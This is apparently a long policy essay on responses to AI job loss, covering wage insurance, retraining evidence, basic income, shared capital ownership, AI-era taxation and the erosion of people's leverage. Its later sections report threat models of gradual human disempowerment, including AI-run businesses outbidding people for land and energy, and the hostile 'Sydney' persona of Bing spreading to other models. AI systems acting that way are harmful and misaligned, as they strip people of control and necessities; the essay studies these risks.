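Unemployment insurance stops when a person finds a job, even a much worse one. Wage insurance starts at that point and makes up part of the difference in pay. The economist Robert Litan returned to the idea in 2026 with a costed proposal for "transition insurance", under the title *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Two decades earlier, Litan had helped to design a version for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, Lael Brainard, Litan and Nicholas Warren proposed to pay:

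annual benefit = half of (old pay − new pay), up to $10,000, for two years

If an accountant earning $80,000 loses the job to AI and finds another at $55,000, the loss is $25,000 a year. Half of that is $12,500, which is above the $10,000 cap, so the accountant receives $10,000 a year. Total income is $65,000 for the first two years and $55,000 after that. If the pay gap lasted ten years, the accountant would lose $250,000 and get back $20,000, or 8%.

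Brainard and colleagues estimated the cost at about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. It would be higher now, because prices have risen by about 70% since they wrote. If the cap had kept up with prices, it would be about $17,000, and the accountant would receive the full $12,500. The cap matters more for AI than it did for offshoring, because many of the exposed jobs are well paid. With the cap at $10,000, a programmer whose pay fell from $160,000 to $90,000 would get the same amount as the accountant, which is one seventh of the programmer's loss.

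The payment also changes which jobs people accept. Without it, the accountant might turn down a $55,000 job and spend a year looking for one that pays $65,000. The payment raises the accountant's income in the $55,000 job to $65,000 right away, and the accountant starts to build experience in a new firm. But the subsidy could also reward people for taking jobs that waste their skills.

### What happened when governments tried

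The United States has run most of these programmes before, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Congress created TAA in 1962 to give retraining and longer benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The eligibility rules were so strict that no worker qualified until 1969. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the people it was meant for.

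In their study of the China shock, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme built for workers who lose their jobs to imports, supplied only 23 cents of that. Disability insurance supplied more than $8, as many people moved onto a benefit that they could lose by going back to work.

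Estimates of how much TAA helped the workers it did reach depend on the method of evaluation. A study for the Labor Department, finished in 2012, matched TAA participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance. After four years, participants worked about as much as the others but earned less. Matching cannot rule out that people who entered TAA already had worse prospects. Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by comparing workers whose cases went to more lenient or stricter officials. Workers could not choose their official, so similar groups got different decisions by chance. Those who got into TAA earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The new skills seem to have lost their value, or other workers caught up.

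Ordinary government training has a weaker record. An experiment in 28 areas of the United States in the 2010s randomly assigned jobseekers to different levels of help. One-to-one counselling raised earnings modestly, but also offering money for training did not raise them further within two and a half years. This may be partly because many people without the offer found training elsewhere.

Programmes that train people for particular employers and industries do much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which participants earned 12 to 34% more after training. Those programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid people, so their results may not carry over to a laid-off 50-year-old accountant. Some of the best results came from training for computer support, work that AI can increasingly do.

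The most encouraging American evidence is for wage insurance, which TAA offered from 2002 to workers aged 50 or over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should otherwise have been nearly identical, so the insurance probably caused any sudden difference at 50. Eligible workers earned over $18,000 (26%) more in the next four years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. Extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment benefits covered the full cost. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the rise in the chance of being employed at 8 to 17%.

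In its last years, the American scheme paid at most $10,000 over two years, and only to workers whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000, so the accountant on $55,000 would have received nothing. Congress let TAA lapse in 2022.

Canada tested a more generous payment in the 1990s with less success. Researchers randomly offered some displaced workers three quarters of any drop in pay for up to two years if they found full-time work within about six months. The offer raised the share who found such work in time by only about four percentage points and barely reduced spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic also considers German evidence discouraging. Wage insurance still looks like a reasonable bet for older workers, but one good American study of people close to 50 is not enough to show that it would pay for itself across a whole economy.

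### Whether there are jobs to move to

All these programmes need enough jobs for workers to move to. The extreme scenario for 2030 gives some support for expecting them, because wages outside cognitive occupations are a third higher than without AI. Displaced office workers would have good reason to become builders or nurses, and the main obstacle would be making the move. But if robots improved quickly, which the model rules out, retrained workers might have to move again.

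Even when there are vacancies, helping one jobseeker can hurt another. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) by randomly varying how many young, educated jobseekers in each of 235 areas got intensive help with their search. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work within eight months, but some of their gain came at the expense of nearby jobseekers who did not, especially where the labour market was weak. If an evaluation only compares the two groups, a job that one person gets at another's expense looks like a success. The favourable results for wage insurance could partly reflect the same effect, which would grow if AI put many people out of work at once.

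Retraining workers also requires knowing which jobs will last. AI Frontiers notes that it is still unclear which industries workers should retrain for. Choosing a two-year course means predicting what AI will be unable to do in two years, and METR's measure of AI's abilities grew eightfold in one year. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* adds that if whole industries become obsolete, workers can neither wait for them to recover nor find similar roles elsewhere. The high adaptability that Manning and colleagues found may also be less useful then, because a lawyer's savings and contacts help less when every firm needs fewer lawyers than when one firm closes.

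Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon reject the approach altogether. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. TAA's history supports the claim of past failure, but the concern about idleness applies less to wage insurance, which pays only people who work.

Supporters of these programmes argue that wage insurance does not require officials to predict which occupations will survive, because workers choose their own jobs. Training programmes can similarly let employers choose which jobs to train people for. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass to pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee position they create, so that all the training is tied to a job. Supporters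 also argue that a government need not decide whether AI caused a particular layoff, a judgement TAA officials had to make about imports. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends better support for people who lose a job for any reason.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. The same Anthropic paper describes an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme, which Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning would start at about TAA's old budget of $700 million a year and expand if displacement grew. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises by eight percentage points, or roughly 14 million people, and the starting budget would give each of them $50 a year. Supporters reply that the budget would not stay at that level. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two tiers of support: adjustment insurance for displaced workers, which includes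 retraining and wage insurance, and a guaranteed income if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Anthropic also concedes that realistic retraining and job-matching might not restore full employment, in which case it would support rules to slow displacement.

This makes the position a sensible first step if AI harms workers by eliminating their jobs. It offers much less if pay falls first, as Imas and colleagues predict. An accountant whose pay drops from $80,000 to $55,000 in the same job loses as much as one who has to change jobs, but would get nothing from unemployment insurance or wage insurance.

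## The case for giving everyone a claim on what AI produces

Wage insurance and retraining help people who have lost a job. Other economists and writers would give everyone a claim on the economy's output, whether or not they work. Their argument starts with how unequally assets are owned. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, labour income barely changes while capital income rises by 81%. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, so most of that increase would go to them. Retraining can move a worker into a better-paid job, but it doesn't give them any of the income from assets.

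Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that governments already know how to support people who do not work. Children, pensioners and full-time carers have little labour or capital to sell, and fewer than half of Americans have a job. Pensions, public health insurance, free schools and unemployment benefits already support many of the rest. Bruenig thinks technology that raises output makes these programmes easier to provide. That is true for society as a whole, but a government can spend the extra output only if it can tax it. Voters may also be less willing to support a healthy 35-year-old than a pensioner who worked for 40 years.

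Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* cites earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs on whether people should have to work to receive a payment. When the economic value of labour collapses, a work requirement makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to work. For example, work might make society more stable or give workers a routine whose value they underrate. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the same payment whether or not they work.

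### Who controls the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main schemes for sharing income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include robots that can do physical work. They order the schemes by how much control people would get over the capital that produces the income, and set aside how a government would raise the money.

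| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | None |
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions | They vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services, paid for by a state-owned investment fund | The state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
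| Universal basic capital | Income-producing assets, such as shares, as their own property | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Assets, plus a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy the equipment | They can stop production directly |

The options in the middle of the table matter most for current policy. A government that pays a basic income has to keep taxing firms, and firms can move abroad. Sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital have an advantage here because shareholders receive dividends wherever the firm goes.

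Trammell and Ho acknowledge that kill switches might sound cartoonish, and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would be very dangerous. They include kill switches because they see them as comparable to strikes. Nurses can stop a hospital by staying at home, but people who live on dividends have nothing similar to withhold. At the other end of the range of options, they know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

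The ordering is only approximate. A state fund that votes a large block of shares could influence a company more than millions of citizens who each own a few and rarely vote. Universal basic services, in which the government provides necessities such as food and housing, do not fit the ordering well because they differ from a basic income mainly in what people can buy. Norway's fund comes close to this model because it pays for public services, whereas Alaska's pays residents a dividend.

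Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state should buy shares for people instead of leaving them to buy their own with a basic income. One is that people may save too little or invest badly, especially if they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Russia's experience suggests that handing out assets does not solve this problem. In 1992, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small group ended up with much of Russian industry. A government could forbid people to sell, but then they could not use the asset to pay for a house or an operation.

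Another reason to give everyone a claim is that each person's ownership also protects other people. If a few owners controlled most of an economy run by machines, they could use their wealth to dominate politics, or even to build private armies of drones. Each person who buys a share makes this slightly less likely, but has little reason to consider the benefit to others when deciding whether to buy. People would therefore buy less capital than would be good for society.

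The remaining reason is that a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot reach, and can vote as one shareholder without having to organise millions. This favours a state fund over individual accounts. Concentrated power is the hardest concern to address with cash alone, since a government could deal with poor saving more simply, for example by putting part of each payment into an index fund by default.

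### What Anthropic's shares would give their owners

Shares bring control only if they carry enough votes. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes the central challenge as "making sure the gains are widely shared", and the company supports investment accounts for everyone. But Anthropic's own shares would give account holders almost no control.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Even if citizens owned every other share, they could not outvote the founders on those matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the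 vote. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

Public shareholders would still own part of the company's profits, but they could not force it to pay a dividend, because in American companies the board decides whether to pay one. A citizen who needed cash could sell the shares, but would then lose any claim on future profits.

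One argument for such a structure is that a trust with no financial stake may be more willing than ordinary shareholders to put safety before profit. Anthropic is also not unusual, since the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that give them a majority of votes. Trammell and Ho note that universal basic capital could consist of voting or non-voting shares. A government could insist on voting shares or change company law, but it would need political power over the companies to do so. The extra control that universal basic capital offers would then depend on that power, as a basic income does.

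### How much a fund could pay

The income from a fund is easy to estimate:

annual payment per person = fund size × payout rate ÷ population

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, was worth about 20 trillion kroner in late 2025. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of it a year, the return they expect after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value. Norway has about 5.6 million people:

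20 trillion × 0.03 ÷ 5.6 million = about 107,000 kroner, or $10,600

That would be a substantial basic income if Norway paid it out in cash. But Norway had decades of oil revenue and has few people. To pay each of 342 million Americans $10,600 a year at the same rate, the United States would need a fund of about $121 trillion. All the shares on its stock market were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. A more realistic fund that owned a tenth of those shares would pay about $600 a person each year. If share values rose in line with capital income in the extreme scenario, the payment would rise to about $1,100.

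The government would also have to get the shares. It could borrow to buy them, but it would gain only if they returned more than the interest on the debt. If investors already expect large profits from AI, share prices will already reflect those profits. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless recommend considering such funds before the labour share falls, because the funds work as insurance. A fund would be worth most if capital came to take most of the income, which is when people who live on wages would need help.

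In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed a way for the public to get the shares without buying them. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value. If the public kept the shares, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, so the plan would work like an annual wealth tax and could discourage people from investing in new companies.

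### Taxes when wages shrink

Most of the other schemes need tax revenue, and governments get much of theirs from pay. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the capital share of income, and *ε* measures how much less people work when tax takes more of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and the capital share is 40%, a labour tax could raise up to 46% of output, at a tax rate of 77%. With a capital share of 80%, it could raise at most 18%, even at a rate of 91%. American governments currently collect about 25% of GDP from all taxes, so at that capital share no tax on pay could fund even today's spending as a share of GDP. Revenue could still rise in dollars if output grew quickly enough, but it would grow more slowly than output.

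#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value added tax (VAT), once people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming. If a 25% tax raises the price of a $100 purchase to $125, the government gets a fifth of what the buyer spends, whether the money came from work or from shares. A constant consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. Because the rate is the same every year, the tax gives people no reason to spend sooner rather than save.

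In a model with no human work, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could make everyone's consumption almost equal without discouraging saving. Korinek and Lockwood do not expect this to work as well in practice. They estimate that replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of 37.5%. Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take a transfer of 9% of GDP, which on the same assumptions would add about 13.5 percentage points, for a total of 51%.

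At such rates, many people would avoid the tax by paying plumbers in cash or doing more for themselves. The harm from these distortions tends to grow with the square of the rate, so a 50% tax would do about 25 times as much harm as a 10% tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest reducing the damage by taxing some goods more than others, which economists usually advise against today. An unexpected increase would also hit pensioners who had already paid tax on their wages and were now spending their savings. A billionaire who reinvested every dollar would pay no tax until they spent the money, and could meanwhile buy control of more companies.

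#### Capital

A tax on capital income would reach that billionaire immediately. The standard objection is that it reduces investment. Suppose a firm will build a data centre only if it expects to earn 6% a year after tax. A tax on that 6%, which economists call the normal return, would lead the firm to build fewer data centres. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can always replace such a tax with a consumption tax and make some people better off and nobody worse off.

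In the Anthropic Institute's model, wages depend heavily on how easily the supply of capital can grow, so a tax that slowed its growth could reduce the wages of the workers it was supposed to help. Korinek and Lockwood still favour some tax on the normal return if evasion limits the consumption tax, because a small tax on capital redistributes a lot and does little harm. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez are more favourable to taxing capital, and recommended taxing capital income in today's economy without exempting the normal return.

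Consumption taxes would also fail if AI systems themselves used most of what the economy produced, since there would be few human purchases to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to a harvest, in which people can take more now or leave more to grow and take more later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% of the capital. If the stock of AI capital was 100 and grew by 10% in a year, people would take 4 and leave 106. This assumes that a government could still enforce a tax on machines that did nearly everything.

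#### Rents

In economics, a rent is any return above the minimum that would have persuaded someone to invest. The owner of a city-centre plot did not create the land, so a tax on its unimproved value does not reduce the amount of land. The same reasoning applies to radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits. If an AI company would have built a model for a 10% return and earns 40%, the government could tax much of the difference without changing the company's decision to build it.

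However, the tax office cannot easily tell which part of a profit is rent. Investors who backed ten AI companies, nine of which failed, may have invested only because they hoped a survivor would return 40%. A fair tax would have to compensate them for the failures at the same rate as it taxed the success, which governments find difficult. Korinek and Lockwood think working out how to identify rents will become more worthwhile as capital's share of income grows.

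#### AI use

A government could also tax AI directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on each $1.00 of tokens sold. The cloud company that runs the model would check the AI company's reported tokens against its own records. If it could not verify them, it would charge an average amount for that type of model or, as a last resort, require the AI company to let auditors inspect how the model generates text. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the inspections would work today.

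A firm could avoid the tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, because there would be no bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international registry and monitoring how owners use them, but this seems like too much surveillance for enforcing a sales tax. In response to the objection that the tax would drive AI companies abroad or keep useful AI expensive, they say governments could exempt small firms and wait until AI was producing transformative growth. They expect the administrative cost to be large, but much smaller than the revenue that governments would otherwise lose.

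An alternative is to tax computation. Irwin and colleagues object that if a model became twice as efficient, the government would collect half as much tax for the same output, whereas the number of tokens would not change. But they propose taxing tokens as a percentage of the bill, and greater efficiency would probably lower prices and shrink that tax too.

The proposal may also raise little money. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumers, because taxing business purchases would discourage investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax. If American consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI subscriptions, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, or about $30 per resident. A general consumption tax would also cover what households buy from the insurer.

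Taxes can also change how much firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which workers are also customers. A firm that automates saves on its own wages, but its workers then spend less, which hurts other firms. Firms therefore automate more than would be best even for their combined profits. In the model, a basic income or a tax on capital income doesn't solve this problem, because neither changes a firm's incentive to replace the next worker. Retraining and giving workers shares in firms partly solve it, and a tax on automation solves it completely. Korinek and Lockwood, who leave aside taxes meant to steer technology, would wait to tax robots and computing power until AGI dominates the economy, because taxing them earlier would discourage investment.

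### DeepMind's comparison of policies

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, written for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluated eleven of the available policies. They assessed how each would affect people's welfare and resilience and, separately, their agency, meaning how much power it gives them over their own lives and how much say in democratic decisions. They also considered how well each policy would hold up in different scenarios and how feasible it would be. Both work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company would pay many of the taxes under discussion. The institute states that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

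A Google DeepMind research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated evaluation with multiple agents to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends introducing policies in phases, choosing those that a government would regret least if its forecast were wrong. The main policy would be a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy for selected sectors.

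A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and less as they earn more:

payment = guaranteed amount − withdrawal rate × earnings

Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 and the withdrawal rate is 40%. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000. Someone who earns $20,000 gets $4,000 and has $24,000 in total. The payment reaches zero at $30,000 of earnings. A basic income of $12,000, together with a 40% tax on the first $30,000 of earnings, would leave each of these people with the same total as the guarantee does. But the basic income would go to everyone and cost about $4.1 trillion a year, and the government would have to collect much of it back from people who did not need it.

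This would suit a government that does not know what AI will do. The programme stays small if few people lose income and grows without a new law if many do, and officials never have to decide whether AI was responsible. It also covers people who keep their jobs but earn less, whom unemployment insurance and wage insurance miss. But payments depend on how low a person's income is, not on how much it has fallen, so the accountant whose pay dropped from $80,000 to $55,000 would get nothing in this example.

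A negative income tax would give people no more control over capital than a basic income does. Anyone who puts agency first could accept all the estimates of the tax's effect on welfare and still prefer universal basic capital. Automated agents can apply the same criteria to many policies, but people still have to decide how much each criterion should count. The results also can't be checked against a real AI transition, because there hasn't been one yet.

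### People in countries without a leading AI firm

Most of these schemes assume that the government can tax or own the companies that profit from AI, but the leading developers are nearly all in the United States and China. A call centre worker in Manila could lose their job to an American company's AI, and the profits would go to shareholders whom the Philippine government cannot tax. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek writes that the problem of income distribution is most severe at the global level.

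Profits are also easy to move. An AI company's most valuable assets are its models and patents, and it can transfer them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The company's other branches then pay the subsidiary to use them, so much of the profit is reported there. Irwin and colleagues warn that this could deepen the fiscal crisis that falling revenue from wage taxes might cause.

More than 135 countries tried to limit such moves in 2021, when they agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in a tax haven, governments can collect the missing 10%. The haven has the first right to collect it, followed usually by the parent company's home country. A country where the company only has customers gets little or nothing. In January 2026, the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the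 parts of the system that let other countries tax profits booked elsewhere.

A companion agreement would have given customers' countries the right to tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above 10% of revenue, divided in proportion to sales. If an AI company made a profit of $40 billion on revenue of $100 billion, $30 billion would be above the threshold, and a quarter of that is $7.5 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $75 million and, at a rate of 20%, would collect $15 million. Even this modest plan needed American support and never took effect.

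Some countries have acted alone by taxing the revenue of digital companies, most of which are American. The United States threatened those countries with tariffs, and Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks. Irwin and colleagues expect similar resistance to a token tax. They suggest that groups of countries introduce one together, since the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

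They also see the token tax as a way to share AI's gains between countries, because governments would collect it where people use AI rather than where companies run the models. A Kenyan user's subscription would bring revenue to Kenya. But the user might be the one paying the tax. If the company charges Kenyans the old price plus the tax, the money passes from Kenyan users to the Kenyan government, and the company's owners lose only the income from customers who cancel. The owners contribute more if competition or tight household budgets force the company to lower its pre-tax price. The tax would help pay for Kenyan public services, but it might transfer little wealth from California.

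Governments can also gain a share of what AI produces by investing in foreign companies. Norway has no leading AI developer, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. Poor countries could also benefit from owning such shares, especially as a hedge against AI replacing their workers, but they have little money to invest and often pay high interest when they borrow.

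AI companies could instead promise to share their profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of world output. A sum equal to 1% of world output, divided equally, would give every person about $140 a year. That is very little in Norway but a large addition to income in the poorest countries. A company might agree while such profits seem unlikely, then try to escape the promise once they arrive. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a stake of about 26%.

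Governments could make the payments themselves, but they have been far less generous to foreigners than to their own citizens. Rich countries spend about a fifth of their national output on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home. In 2024, they gave about 0.3% of national income in foreign aid, below the 0.7% target the United Nations set in 1970.

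## The case for protecting people's leverage over firms and the state

Rich countries spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners, and one explanation is that they need their citizens. A French nurse can vote against the French government or go on strike, while a farmer in Malawi can do neither. Sympathy for compatriots also explains some of the difference, but people who want institutions to protect leverage argue that rights and transfers last only while those in power need the people who receive them. On this view, a society that secured everyone's income but let their leverage disappear might lose the income as well.

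People could lose leverage if AI takes over most of their work. As a rough illustration, suppose people's work accounts for 60% of output and everyone can threaten to stop for two months a year. The threatened loss is 0.60 × 2/12 = 10% of annual output. To avoid it, rulers who care only about money would pay a transfer worth 9% of GDP, which is the amount that would compensate cognitive workers in the extreme scenario for 2030. If people's share of output falls to 5%, the threatened loss is only 0.8%, and the same rulers would refuse. Output is an imperfect measure of leverage, though, because leverage depends mostly on how hard people are to replace, and a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a whole country's flights.

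### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, state and culture as these come to depend on them less. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that suddenly seizes control or a person who misuses one, but this process requires neither.

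Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that these three systems mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer also earns money by doing something useful.

People keep firms and the state responsive in two ways. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the dependence of firms and the state on human work and thought, and it works even when nobody intends it. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers who will obey if it wants to crush a protest. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and local commanders,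 who had no clear orders from Berlin, decided not to use force. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever lived without it.

AI could weaken people's leverage over firms both as workers and as consumers. Workers whom a firm can easily replace gain little by striking, and people without wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. AI could also make existing problems worse. For example, social media companies already profit from posts that people find hard to stop reading, and more capable systems would be better at producing them.

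Ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited the damage they can do. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out with its followers. If AI systems could write its messages and pass them on, it could outlast the people it harmed. The evidence for this is still slight. In 2023, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from the posts, and people found they could easily get models from other companies to imitate it. Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

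The three systems can sometimes correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but they can also spread harm to one another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to sway politicians and the public. Similarly, a company that profits from replacing workers can pay for lobbying that makes replacement easier, then use the added profits to lobby more.

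A policy that frees people from one dependence can create another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People no longer rely on employers, but they now rely on a government that controls their income and no longer needs their taxes, because its revenue comes from a few companies. This is a serious objection to relying on transfers alone. Shared ownership would avoid the problem only if people could defend their shares.

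If people lost influence in all three systems, they might remain rich but have no say in how the world developed. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they could not afford necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They argue that this could happen without anyone planning it, because each manager or minister who hands a decision to AI may only be keeping up with rivals. That is plausible for the early steps, but extinction would also require governments to let AI systems control most resources and then fail to reverse course as people went hungry.

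### Why those in power might stop investing in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more weight on the people and organisations that control AI. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some states with large oil revenues to neglect their citizens. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes the intelligence curse as governments and companies losing their incentive to invest in people after they create AGI. A government that lives on AI revenue may gain more from building power stations than from building schools. Drago and Laine therefore warn that a basic income might never come.

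In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho starts from the premise that owners of capital, skilled professionals and labourers have always depended on one another. Governments built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions. If elites no longer needed other people's work or military service, they would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

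Some of the leverage workers lose could pass to AI companies. A firm that supplied much of a country's cognitive work could threaten to withhold that work, much as a union threatens to strike. Carvalho expects the leading firms to be mainly in the United States and China, so most governments would negotiate with a supplier they could not replace or tax effectively.

Leverage could also disappear inside organisations. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers by what they did during the covid-19 pandemic. Networkers could work from home because they received information, applied their knowledge to it and sent instructions to others. Caretakers had to go out because they looked after people and things in particular places. Myerson argues that AI could in principle learn any job a person can do remotely.

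In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and telephone made people who processed information more useful. Large organisations came to employ a literate middle class, which may have helped democracy spread. Myerson fears that AI will have the opposite effect, pushing people back towards caretaking and leaving fewer people directing larger organisations.

AI could sharply reduce the number of managers an organisation needs. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 front-line workers and each manager can supervise ten people. It needs 1,000 managers for the workers, and another 111 in the three levels above them. If AI lets each manager supervise 100 people, the organisation needs only 101 managers. Any of the 1,010 who are no longer needed could have questioned an order, delayed it or told a journalist about it. Myerson does not show that organisations have begun to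 change in this way, and the link between middle-class office work and democracy is hard to separate from the effects of rising incomes and education.

### How long commitments would last without leverage

The argument so far depends on the assumption that powerful people help others mainly because they have to. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht compares three views of what would happen if AI did all human work.

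On the thin veneer view, welfare and democracy rest on people's bargaining power. Once workers could no longer strike, governments and owners would have no reason to provide more than they wished to. People would not have leverage as consumers either. If a government taxed the owners of AI to pay people who then bought the owners' products, total spending would be much the same as if it had left the money with the owners.

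On the deep utopia view, people want to look after one another and have lacked only the resources to do so. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, points out that societies have given more to welfare and charity as they have grown richer. AI might also make today's standard of living very cheap. Leicht accepts that giving has grown with wealth but doubts that this trend will continue without a clear reason. Cheaper production also does not guarantee a lower cost of living. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost little to provide today, but nobody sells it, because homes and other goods have improved and become more expensive.

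Leicht favours the thick veneer view, which holds that commitments would outlast people's leverage for a while and then decay. Taxpayers support unemployment benefits partly because they can imagine needing them. If a small group owned everything and had never feared unemployment, its members might eventually wonder why they were paying for these benefits, and by then nobody could force them to continue.

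His example is the American foreign aid agency USAID, whose programmes the government cut although they cost little and reportedly did much good. The agency had operated since 1961, and most of the people it helped had no leverage over American voters. Its history fits both parts of the thick veneer view, since the help lasted more than 60 years and then ended within months. Citizens might keep their support longer than foreign aid recipients did, because cutting it would hurt people the owners lived among. Leicht also thinks full automation is unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the question may never arise in this extreme form.

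### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts treat people as spectators. Jedlička notes that gradual scenarios include many processes that speed up the loss of influence but hardly any that slow it. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance in the past. In 1811 and 1812, the English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their trade. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI.

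These examples show that people resist, and they suggest that leverage affects who wins. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters succeeded partly because studios could not yet produce good scripts without them. The Swing Riots of the early 1830s are a partial exception, because workers who were easy to replace still made replacing them expensive. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines, and although courts punished them harshly, many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

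Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because institutions differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition could force cautious countries to follow the others. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. His most useful point is that if people see the danger early, they can act while employers and governments still need them. However, early conflict could also be violent, and Jedlička does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

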